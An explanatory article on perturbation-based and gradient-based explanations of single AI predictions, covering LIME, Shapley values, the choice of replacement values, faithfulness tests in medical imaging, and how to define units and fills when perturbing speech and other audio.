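# Explaining single AI predictions in speech, video and medical imaging: faithfulness and clinical use

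## How perturbation-based explanations work and what makes one faithful

A machine-learning model that analyzes chest X-rays typically returns a number, such as a 90% probability of pneumonia, without an explanation. A local explanation describes why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. It is narrower than a description of the whole model, since a feature that matters for most patients can be irrelevant for one of them.

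Perturbation-based methods build local explanations by deliberately changing part of an input (a perturbation) and observing how the model's output changes. If hiding a patch of lung lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia from 90% to 40%, the patch mattered to that prediction. These methods require only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, so the same procedure works on a neural network, a set of decision trees or a commercial product whose maker keeps the workings secret.

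Such explanations are useful partly because a model can be accurate for bad reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome to be predicted. The correlation was present in both the training and validation data, so a model that relied on it would have passed the usual accuracy check. An explanation that listed patient ID among the reasons for a prediction would have revealed the problem.

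### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple linear model to a black box's outputs on many perturbed copies of one input. The idea is that a complicated function can look nearly straight close up. In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) applied LIME to a neural network that detects singing in music. The network's input is a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy as brightness.

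1. Divide the input into units. A unit is a piece that the method removes or keeps as a whole. Praher and colleagues cut each spectrogram into five slices of time and four bands of frequency, which gives 20 rectangles. In a photograph the units are usually "super-pixels", patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
2. Sample on/off patterns. Each pattern is a row of 20 ones and zeros, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove". Twenty units allow just over a million patterns, of which the researchers drew 8,192.
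3. Build the altered inputs. Wherever the pattern has a zero, put in a replacement. For the spectrograms this was the mean value; Ribeiro and his co-authors greyed out super-pixels.
4. Query the model on every altered copy and record its output.
5. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that copies with little removed count most.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the on/off patterns.
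7. Read off the weights. A large positive weight means that keeping the unit pushed the output up, and a negative one that it pushed the output down.

The fit in step 6 is weighted least squares. LIME picks the intercept b and the weights w₁ to wₙ that minimise

Σ π(z′) · [ f(z) − (b + w₁z′₁ + … + wₙz′ₙ) ]²

where z′ is an on/off pattern, z the altered input built from it, f(z) the model's output and π(z′) the closeness weight. The sum runs over all sampled patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues set the closeness weight to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, fixes how fast the weight falls. With cosine distance and a width of 0.25, as in the singing example, that formula gives a copy with one of its 20 units missing a weight of 0.99. A copy with half its units missing gets 0.25, and one with 15 missing gets 0.02.

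An implementation of LIME based only on the 2016 paper will differ slightly from the published software. Praher and colleagues found that the code fits an intercept, which the paper leaves out, and measures distance between on/off patterns, whereas the paper describes distance between images. To keep explanations short, the original method first selects a fixed number of units (ten in the photograph example) and then fits weights only for those.

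The linear fit will be poor if the model's response is strongly nonlinear even near the input. Users can check the fit with R², the share of variation in the model's outputs that the linear fit reproduces, though Praher and colleagues remark that nobody quite knows how to interpret its middle range. The units themselves may also be unsuitable. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of patches cannot explain. The random draw in step 2 adds a further difficulty, because with too few samples a second run can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also shows that fitting LIME introduces its own sources of uncertainty.

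### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Leave-one-out occlusion is simpler than LIME. It removes one unit at a time, keeps all the others, and takes the drop in output as that unit's importance. For 20 units, it needs only 21 queries. Suppose an image has two units, A and B, and the model responds as follows.

| Units kept | Model's output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.2 |
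| A and B | 0.9 |

Removing A lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2, so leave-one-out gives A an importance of 0.7. Removing B lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5, so B's importance is 0.4. The two scores add up to 1.1, although the two units together change the output by only 0.8.

The discrepancy comes from an interaction between A and B. Added alone to the empty image, A raises the model's output by 0.4 and B raises it by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.8 rather than 0.5. The extra 0.3 appears only when both are present, so removing either one eliminates it. Leave-one-out therefore counts the full 0.3 twice, once for A and once for B.

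The Shapley value avoids this double counting. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Units are added one at a time, starting from none, and a unit's contribution is how much the output rises when it is added. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the units could be added. With two units, there are two orders. If A is added first, it contributes 0.4 and B then contributes 0.4. If B is added first, it contributes 0.1 and A then contributes 0.7. The averages are 0.55 for A and 0.25 for B, which sum to 0.8. Each unit's value is what it adds alone plus half of the shared 0.3.

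For n units, with v(S) for the output when the model sees only the units in a set S, the value of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

summed over every set S that leaves i out. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out, leave-one-out uses a single term from this sum, the one in which every other unit is already in place.

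That single term can also err in the opposite direction. If the example is changed so that either unit alone is enough to bring the output to 0.9, removing only one of them changes nothing. Leave-one-out then scores both at zero, while their Shapley values are 0.4 each. This could happen with a radiograph that shows the same sign of disease in both lungs. Ribeiro and his co-authors saw the problem in practice when a rival procedure that removed words one after another did badly on decision trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

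Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the Shapley value its standing in machine learning, under the name SHAP. They considered all explanations that take the form of a sum with one number per unit, and proved that only the Shapley values meet three conditions:

- the numbers add up to the model's actual output, counting from a base value;
- a unit that is absent from the input gets zero;
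- if a model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall.

The theorem is weaker support than it may seem because it takes v(S) as given. Whoever computes the explanation must still choose what the model receives in place of the missing units, and a different replacement gives different Shapley values.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of units. Sarpong and Commey call this generally infeasible beyond about 20 units, so software estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression can produce these estimates with different closeness weights. LIME gives a copy less weight the more units it is missing. The weights that yield Shapley values are symmetrical, so a copy with one unit left counts as much as a copy with one unit missing, and copies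 missing half their units count least.

LIME's usual weights, which its inventors chose by rule of thumb, do not in general give Shapley values. In the two-unit example, if the intact image has weight 1, each image with one unit missing has weight 0.5, and the empty image has weight 0.1, LIME gives 0.64 for A and 0.34 for B. The more the weights favour copies close to the original, the closer these scores get to the leave-one-out scores of 0.7 and 0.4.

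The same model and image have produced three sets of numbers, all computed correctly. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a single unit from an otherwise complete image, while the Shapley value divides among the units the whole difference between the model's output for an empty image and for a full one. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods rest on different choices of this kind, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model. Such disagreement is common. They cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

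### Heat maps from gradients

Clinical experiments have mostly tested explanations trained on experts' annotations, written explanations, and especially heat maps computed from gradients, rather than perturbation-based explanations. A heat map, or saliency map, is laid over the input and colours each part by its estimated importance. LIME and occlusion can also produce heat maps, but gradient methods do so without altering the image.

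The best known is Grad-CAM. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of learned filters. Each filter in the last such layer produces a small grid that shows where its pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score for one diagnosis with respect to every cell of every grid, which is how fast the score would change if the cell's value changed slightly. It averages the gradients over each grid to get one weight per filter, multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, and sets negative totals to zero. Software then enlarges the result to cover the image. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measured 14 by 14 cells, so the smooth heatmap on the screen comes from 196 numbers.

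Grad-CAM takes less computation than occlusion because it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, while occlusion needs a new query for every patch. It also avoids running the model on partly covered images. However, it requires access to the network's internals, and it does not test what the output would be without the highlighted region.

A gradient measures the response to a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the response to removal. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function 1 − e^(−5x). Taking x from 1 down to 0 lowers the output by 0.993, yet the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a plain gradient map would show a crucial feature as nearly irrelevant. They also note that Grad-CAM's averaging step can produce maps that misrepresent the prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps closely resembled occlusion maps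 on an example photograph of a cat and a dog. This is encouraging for Grad-CAM, but it doesn't justify treating a clinical result about Grad-CAM as a result about LIME or SHAP.

### Faithful, plausible or useful

A hypothetical hospital X-rays its sickest patients with one portable scanner, which prints a label in the corner of every image. A model trained on the hospital's images learns to predict disease from the label. A doctor submits an image that contains a lesion, the model reports disease, and the heat map highlights the lesion.

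The heat map is plausible because it highlights the lesion, where the doctor would have looked, and so convinces her. But it is not faithful. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, which here is the label. Covering the label would overturn the prediction, but covering the lesion would not change it. A faithful map would have highlighted the label in the corner of the image, and the doctor might well have dismissed it as a glitch.

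Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because users take it for the model's real reasoning. If developers train an explanation generator to reproduce what experts write or the outlines they draw, it will learn to be plausible, but nothing in the training makes it faithful. Comparing heat maps with a radiologist's outline does not catch this fault, since the map in the scanner case would score perfectly.

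Decision benefit is a separate property: how much an explanation improves a user's decisions compared with the AI's advice alone. The misleading map could help a doctor if it drew her attention to a lesion she had missed. It could also do harm. When the portable scanner breaks down and its label disappears, the model starts to miss sick patients, and a doctor whom earlier maps had persuaded to trust the model may accept its errors.

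Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions explained by punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the explanations have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful, and a faithful explanation may not improve decisions.

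LIME's explanations sometimes help people judge a model. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the model at first, and three did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

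In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models that verifiably relied on planted false signals. The explanations they tested were ineffective when the user did not know what the signal was, particularly when it was inconspicuous, such as a blurred background. Heat-map-style explanations also sometimes flagged a false signal that the model was not using. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, having measured a significant amount of information about such signals in the explanations. Both findings can be true, because a doctor who looks at one image at a time may miss information that a statistical measure detects.

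Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, take the common view that the way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to remove or restore the image regions it highlights and measure the model's response. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness themselves, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

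Another way to test faithfulness is to explain a model whose reasons are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence for LIME on simple text models, but the result does not necessarily hold for other material. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and establishing it for a given model, task and kind of input.

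Medical images are harder to perturb realistically than reviews. A review with a few words missing still reads much like a review, but an X-ray with a grey block in the middle of the lung is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's output on it may reveal little about how the model processes real patients' X-rays.

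## Why the choice of replacement changes the explanation

A model trained on images needs a value for every pixel, so anyone who removes part of an image has to choose what to replace it with. Sarpong and Commey complain that users rarely see choices of this kind.

In the Shapley formula the choice enters through v(S), the output with only the units in S kept. The usual definition is an average:

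v(S) = E[ f(x_S, R) ]

Here x_S stands for the kept units at their actual values, R for whatever fills the other places, and E for the average over the values R can take. There are three common ways to choose R:

- A fixed baseline is the same every time, such as black pixels, silence in a recording or the average result of a laboratory test.
- Marginal replacement copies the missing values from randomly chosen records in the data, whatever the kept units happen to be.
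- Conditional replacement copies them only from records that match the kept units, which makes v(S) equal to E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a model whose inputs include a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. Suppose the person is 12 and the method removes the licence entry. Marginal replacement fills it in with values from random members of the population, so the model scores many 12-year-olds with licences. Conditional replacement uses values only from other 12-year-olds, so the model never scores a 12-year-old with a licence.

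The two methods agree when the features are statistically independent, but features in real data seldom are. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, as are successive moments of a recording and two blood tests of the same organ's function.

### A feature the model never reads

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the disagreement with the smallest possible example. A record has two features, each 0 or 1. They are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. For a record in which both are 1, the three kinds of replacement give these values:

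| | Fixed baseline of 0 | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, neither kept | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output, first kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output, second kept | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output, both kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of first | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of second | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Marginal and conditional replacement differ only in the row where the method keeps the second feature and replaces the first. Marginal replacement fills in the first feature at random, so the average output is 0.5. Conditional replacement uses only records whose second feature is 1, and in all of those the first feature is also 1, so the output is 1. With conditional replacement, the second feature therefore contributes 0.5 if it comes first in the order and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.25 even though the model doesn't use that feature.

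The fixed baseline also has a problem, because a feature that already equals the baseline scores zero even if the model relies on it. If the baseline were 1 instead of 0, the replacement would be identical to the input and both features would score zero. Similarly, blacking out part of a radiograph has no effect where the image is already black, such as where there is air.

A feature the model doesn't use can receive credit even if it is only partly correlated with one the model does use. Rozenfeld considers a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ. If the first feature has a weight of zero and the second a weight of β, conditional replacement still gives the first a Shapley value of ρβx₁/2, where x₁ is its value in the record.

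### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement. Because that is difficult to compute, they approximated it with marginal replacement by assuming that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that this was a mistake because SHAP should have been defined with marginal replacement.

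Their argument is causal. A patient's real age and blood pressure may influence each other, but the values entered into a program influence only its output. To measure the effect of the age entry, one should therefore set it by hand and leave the other entries as they would otherwise have been, as marginal replacement does. Conditional replacement also changes the other entries to match the new age, which mixes their effects with the effect of age. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional replacement treats correlation as causation and is unsound whenever features are correlated.

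Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health data. They trained a linear model on survey records of 25,535 people to predict five-year mortality from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input. When they included it among the features to be explained, marginal replacement gave it no importance, but conditional replacement gave it some because it is correlated with the features the model did use.

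Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set the features to the population average one by one in that order, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was expected because, in a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in output from setting it to its average, so the test measures the same quantity that the marginal ranking is based on. The test still fairly reflects what a rejected applicant wants to know, since changing a feature that the bank's model ignores will not help them get a loan.

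The best argument for conditional replacement is that it avoids impossible records. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object that marginal replacement combines parts of different records and runs the model on the results, where it has had no training and its output could be anything. The two-feature example shows how much this can change an explanation if we replace the model x₁ with x₁ + 2(x₁ − x₂). The features are equal in every real record, so the extra term is zero and the two models agree on all real data. Yet the marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) change from 0.5 and 0 to 1.5 and −1, while the conditional values stay at 0.25 each.

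Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional replacement on synthetic data. They generated 10,000 records of 20 numbers each. In 99% of the records, all 20 were noisy readings of a single hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if it gave those five readings the five highest scores. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The error rate with conditional replacement was much lower.

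Splicing caused this because mixing readings from two ordinary records can produce a real outlier, so the detector flagged combinations that the method itself had created. However, two features of the experiment favour the conditional side. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew the conditional distribution exactly, which never happens with real records. They also judged correctness by how the outliers were produced, which describes the data and only indirectly the detector.

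Sometimes the user cares about the data rather than the model. Chen and colleagues took measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional replacement spread credit back over the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal replacement did. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would prefer that ranking. But changing the model instead of the explanation had the same effect. With marginal replacement, a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes did better than the sparse one.

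Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. This follows if the aim is faithfulness, because an explanation that credits a feature the model doesn't use is not faithful. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used tools take this approach by defaulting to marginal replacement, although it considers conditional replacement the relevant choice for asking which features carry information. Rozenfeld rejects conditional replacement outright but concedes that marginal replacement forces models to extrapolate, and describes this as a practical problem that can often be at least partly fixed.

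For a neural network that reads images, the main problem can be the practical one. As a compromise, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes setting the kept features by hand, as in marginal replacement, but discarding the combinations that a separate classifier judges unrealistic. This protects the explanation from the model's behavior on impossible inputs. But when the features are perfectly correlated, the explanation cannot also be true to the model. In the two-feature example, the filter would leave only matching pairs, and both features would get 0.25 again.

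*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) argues instead that marginal values capture only direct effects. If smoking damages the lungs and a model reads both smoking history and lung function, a marginal explanation does not credit smoking for its effect through lung function. Including such indirect effects requires a causal diagram of the features, which someone has to supply and justify.

Users may not share theorists' concern about impossible records. One version of Shapley values draws each missing feature separately, which breaks even the correlations among the replacements and so produces more impossible records than ordinary marginal replacement. Yet analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated this version the clearest of those they saw.

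### Outputs on inputs that could never occur

Researchers who explain image predictions mostly use a fixed baseline, which makes unrealistic inputs very hard to avoid. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their network correctly finds a tumour in a brain MRI scan, but when they black out patches unrelated to the tumour, the prediction changes to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible.

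The model consistently erred towards "healthy" on masked scans, even when the researchers avoided masking the central patches, which were most likely to contain the tumour. If blacking out any patch lowers the predicted probability of a tumour, LIME will give positive weights to patches of ordinary tissue, and they will appear on the heat map as evidence of disease.

Sridhar and colleagues measure this "missingness bias" by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs and on clean ones:

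bias = Σ p(c) · ln[ p(c) / q(c) ]

where p(c) is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class c and q(c) is the share of clean inputs. If a model calls 50% of clean scans healthy and 80% of masked ones, the bias is 0.19. If the shares do not change, it is zero. The measure needs no expert labels, so a developer can compute it before trusting any explanation. A low value is only partly reassuring, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

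Their remedy is a linear correction to the model's outputs, which leaves the model itself unchanged. They fit it so that the output on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the original as closely as possible. The correction reduced the bias on medical images, text and patient records, often at least as much as retraining the model on masked inputs did. Replacing black patches with average values helped inconsistently. A decision-tree system with built-in handling of missing values did worse on two sets of records when the researchers used that feature. The bias measure doesn't capture one drawback of the correction, which is that LIME or SHAP then explains the model and the correction together, while the hospital uses the model alone.

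Replacements other than black patches can also change a model's prediction. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, altered randomly chosen pixels in photographs by deleting them, blurring them or setting them to the average colour. Most of the content remained visible and a person could easily have named the object, but the predictions changed, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. These are selected examples, so they show that the effect occurs but not how often. Because the pixels were chosen at random, the changes don't show which pixels mattered. A model can behave differently on unrealistic samples than on real ones, and an explanation method that relies on such samples can then give misleading results.

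### Information in the shape of the gap

A mask can reveal what it covers. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that must say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, and blacking out the highlighted pixels removes it. But the position of the black area still shows which side the object was on. The paper goes on to measure this problem in real photographs.

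They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They generated explanations with gradient-based methods and turned each one into a black-and-white mask marking the most important pixels. They then trained a network to name the class from the mask alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

This matters most when researchers test an explanation by removing the important pixels and training a new classifier on what is left. They expect accuracy to collapse if the explanation was good. Rong and colleagues show that the information about the class left in the filled image is a sum of three terms:

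I(image; class) = I(class; image | mask) + I(class; mask) − I(class; mask | image)

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to the filled image. With a single fill colour, the mask can be worked out from the filled image, so the third term is zero and the result includes all the information in the mask. The new classifier then does well by recognising the outline of the gap, so a good explanation scores badly.

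LIME and occlusion query the original model without retraining it, so the model has not learned what the outlines of the replaced regions mean. But the outlines remain in the image, and a network that responds to shapes may respond to them.

Rong and colleagues propose a fill that is harder to detect. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. This works because neighbouring pixels are similar (their correlation in CIFAR-10 is 0.89). The fill also made the tests more consistent. Researchers can remove the most important pixels first or the least important first, and both orders should rank explanation methods similarly. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was −0.01 with a fixed colour and retraining,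 and 0.61 with the averaged fill. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also uses this fill because standard tests can leak information in this way.

### Generated replacements

A more ambitious solution is to train a generative model on real data and have it fill each gap with something realistic, such as healthy tissue in place of a lesion. If it fills the gap based on what surrounds it, this is a form of conditional replacement, and Frye and colleagues proposed a generative model for that purpose. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the conditional distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated. The explanation then depends on both the model being examined and the one that fills the gaps.

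Even a perfect generator can lead to a misleading explanation. In the two-feature example, if the method removes the first feature and a generator fills it in from the second, which is 1, the generator puts back a 1. The output stays the same, so leave-one-out assigns no importance to the first feature, even though it is the only one the model uses. Similarly, if a tumour is removed from a scan but the swelling around it remains visible, a generator trained on patients with tumours may put the tumour back. A generator trained only on healthy people would not, but it would have to produce an image of a healthy brain with swelling.

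Real generators are also imperfect, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that they can introduce artefacts. Cohen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and had to restrict their test to classes it could generate recognisably. It filled scattered single pixels poorly, so they worked with patches. When more than half of the image was missing, it often just added another object.

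They used the generator to test explanations rather than to make them. Their procedure takes the patches that an explanation ranks highest, from 10% to 50% of the image, and the generator repaints them as the class the model ranked second, such as a different animal. The explanation passes if the model now predicts that class. Requiring that particular class rules out the odd changes in prediction that damaged images cause, such as from an animal to a "jigsaw puzzle". A further weighting checks that the evidence for the new class lies in the repainted area or where the model had already detected evidence of that class.

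For convolutional networks, the older tests ranked SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, first. The new test favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad did well on the older tests because its maps are scattered, and removing scattered pixels damages an image much as their random masks did. Their explanation is plausible, but the new test has a weakness too. Painting a convincing cat over a large part of a picture may well make a classifier report a cat, whether or not that part mattered to the original prediction. Cohen and colleagues also found that their ranking matched people's preferences better than the older ones did, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

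### Why the replacement decides which method wins

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove that, even for a linear model, the explanation method that does best on the deletion test depends on which replacement is used. The test replaces features in order of claimed importance and records how the output changes.

A linear model multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best ranking depends on both the weight and the value. Occlusion uses both, as do several gradient methods that multiply the gradient by the input. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature, the average change is wᵢ/2, whatever the value of xᵢ. The best methods are then the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which for a linear model depend only on the weight.

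The choice of replacement can reverse the importance ranking even in a simple, fully known model with two features. In one such model, the first feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 1, and the second has a weight of 1 and a value of 3. Replacing each feature with zero changes the output by 2 and 3 respectively, so the second ranks higher. Adding noise instead changes the output by 1 and 0.5 on average, so the first ranks higher. Neither ranking is wrong, because they measure the effects of different interventions.

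The same thing happens in large networks. Picard and colleagues applied more than 15 explanation methods to an image classifier, scored them on over 2,000 photographs, and repeated the scoring with different replacements, including noise, single colours and local averages. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look better by choosing a replacement that suits it.

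The insertion test, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the important pixels first, gave steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues do not consider this a strength. They found that 80% of an insertion score accumulates while the image is still far off-distribution, so the test mainly gives high scores to explanations that quickly restore a recognisable picture.

They also looked for a replacement that removes information while keeping the image realistic, but found that no existing one did both. Those that removed information well pushed images off-distribution, while those that changed the image less left information behind. Filling the gaps with a generative model did not solve the problem either. With most replacements, the classifier made confident predictions even on images that consisted entirely of the replacement.

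They propose computing an image for each model that produces no activation in the network's second-to-last layer, and taking the replacement pixels from that image. This improved the trade-off in their tests, but it requires access to the network's internals, which perturbation methods otherwise don't need. It also means that two models explained on the same scan would have different replacement pixels.

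## Perturbing speech and other sound

Sounds in a recording add together, whereas an object in a photograph hides whatever is behind it, so each pixel belongs to one thing. When a singer and a guitarist perform at the same time, every moment of the recording contains both, and so do many cells of its spectrogram. The rectangles that Praher and colleagues removed in their LIME example could therefore have contained parts of both the voice and the accompaniment. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) describes this lack of occlusion as a defining difference between audio and images, and argues against treating each spectrogram cell as if only one sound could occupy it.

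### Dividing a recording into units

The simplest unit to perturb is a slice of time. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017) introduced SoundLIME, a version of LIME for audio, in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*. They cut one-second excerpts into ten slices of 100 milliseconds and found that anything shorter is not clearly audible. A listener can play an important slice and recognise a syllable or a drum beat. But if a voice and a band sound throughout the excerpt, every slice contains both, so the explanation does not show which of them the model responded to.

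SoundLIME can also remove a frequency band throughout the excerpt, or a rectangular block limited in both time and frequency. In one demonstration, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon divided a 1.6-second excerpt into 24 blocks, using six divisions of time and four of frequency. They kept each block about a quarter of a second long so that a person could still listen to it. Blocks are more specific than slices, but a sung note has a fundamental frequency and harmonics at multiples of it, which spread over several of the four bands. One block therefore contains only part of the voice, mixed with parts of any other sounds in that range, and it sounds muffled or tinny when played alone.

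*audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) uses instruments as the units. A source-separation program splits the recording into tracks such as vocals, drums, bass and piano, which add up to the original. audioLIME cuts the tracks into time segments, switches the pieces on and off, and fits LIME's linear model as usual. Almost anyone can recognise the pieces it picks out, such as the drums in the first three seconds. Because every song is split into the same set of tracks, a researcher can also count how often a model relies on the drums across a collection.

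Poor source separation makes audioLIME's explanations less reliable. If traces of the singer leak into the drum track, switching off the drums also removes some of the voice. audioLIME also cannot show which quality of a voice mattered, such as its roughness or pitch. A recording of one person speaking or coughing has only one source to switch off.

In *CoughLIME*, Wullenweber, Akman and Schuller designed units for recordings of coughs, which a neural network classified as positive or negative for COVID-19. Their program measures loudness over time, rounds it to the nearest 10 decibels and finds the low points. It cuts the recording only at low points below a threshold (75 decibels in their tests), so that a brief dip does not split a cough in two. Each unit is then roughly one cough. A listener can tell which cough counted towards the diagnosis, but not which of its features mattered.

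To compare these units with others, they ran a deletion test on each kind, repeated it with units removed at random, and plotted how many of the network's predictions stayed the same. The area between the two curves covered 19.5% of the graph for the loudness-based units, 13.3% for slices of time, 9.4% for frequency bands, and 4.1% for a mathematical decomposition of the spectrogram into recurring frequency patterns. Correct explanations can still produce a low figure, because even a perfect ranking will do little better than a random one if no single frequency pattern has much effect on the prediction.

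Whole words are an obvious unit for perturbing speech. A forced-alignment program takes a recording and its transcript and finds where each word begins and ends. Anyone who knows the language can recognise a word, but a spoken word carries both its meaning and how the speaker said it. If removing "fine" changes a model's prediction of a caller's mood, the cause could be the word or a sarcastic tone. Words also overlap in the recording, because speakers start to shape the next sound before they have finished the current one, so traces of a removed word remain in its neighbours.

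*SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024), a method for explaining systems that transcribe or translate speech, uses the smallest units. It groups neighbouring spectrogram cells with similar energy into patches, which tend to follow the formants, the bands of strong energy that vocal tract resonances produce. One second of speech fills 8,000 cells, which the middle of the method's three settings groups into 500 patches of about 16 cells each. A phonetician can match a cluster of highlighted patches to a speech sound, but nobody could recognise a single patch by ear. Because the method groups cells only by energy and position, a patch may combine voice with background noise of the same strength.

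### What replaces the missing sound

Most of these methods replace a missing unit with zeros. What a zero means depends on where in the processing it goes.

| Where the zeros go | What they stand for |
|---|---|
| Waveform | Silence |
| Spectrogram of energy | No energy at those frequencies |
| Spectrogram on a logarithmic scale | An energy of one unit, which can be faint or loud depending on the scale |
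| Spectrogram normalised to a mean of zero | The average level |

Setting values to zero thus produces silence in one program and steady noise in another. SPES is in the last row of the table. The software normalises each recording before the model receives it, as is standard in current speech systems, so a zeroed patch has the average energy of the utterance.

Zeroing part of a waveform has two drawbacks. If the cut comes in the middle of a vibration, the signal jumps to zero, which sounds like a click and appears on the spectrogram as a vertical line through all frequencies. A short fade at each edge mostly fixes this. The second drawback is harder to remove, because silence carries information in speech. The consonants p, t and k involve a brief silence while the mouth is closed, and a short gap inserted after the "s" of "slit" can make people hear "split". Pauses also mark hesitation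 and the ends of sentences. A recogniser may therefore interpret a gap created by the explanation method as a consonant or a full stop.

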